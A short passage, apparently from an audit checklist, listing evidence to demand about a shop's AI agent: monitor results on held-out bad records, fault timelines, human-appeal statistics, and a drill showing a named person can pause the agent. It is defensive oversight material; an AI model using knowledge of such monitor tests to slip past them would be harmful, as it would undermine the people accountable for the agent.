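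- The monitors' results on known bad records, including failures that the people who adjust the monitors haven't seen.
- A timeline of the last three real faults, showing when each began, when someone responsible knew, when payments stopped, and when the shop told the people affected.
- The number of refused customers who asked for a person, how long they waited, and how often that person changed the outcome.
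- The name of whoever answers for the agent, and a record of a drill in which that person or a deputy paused it without needing anyone else's permission.
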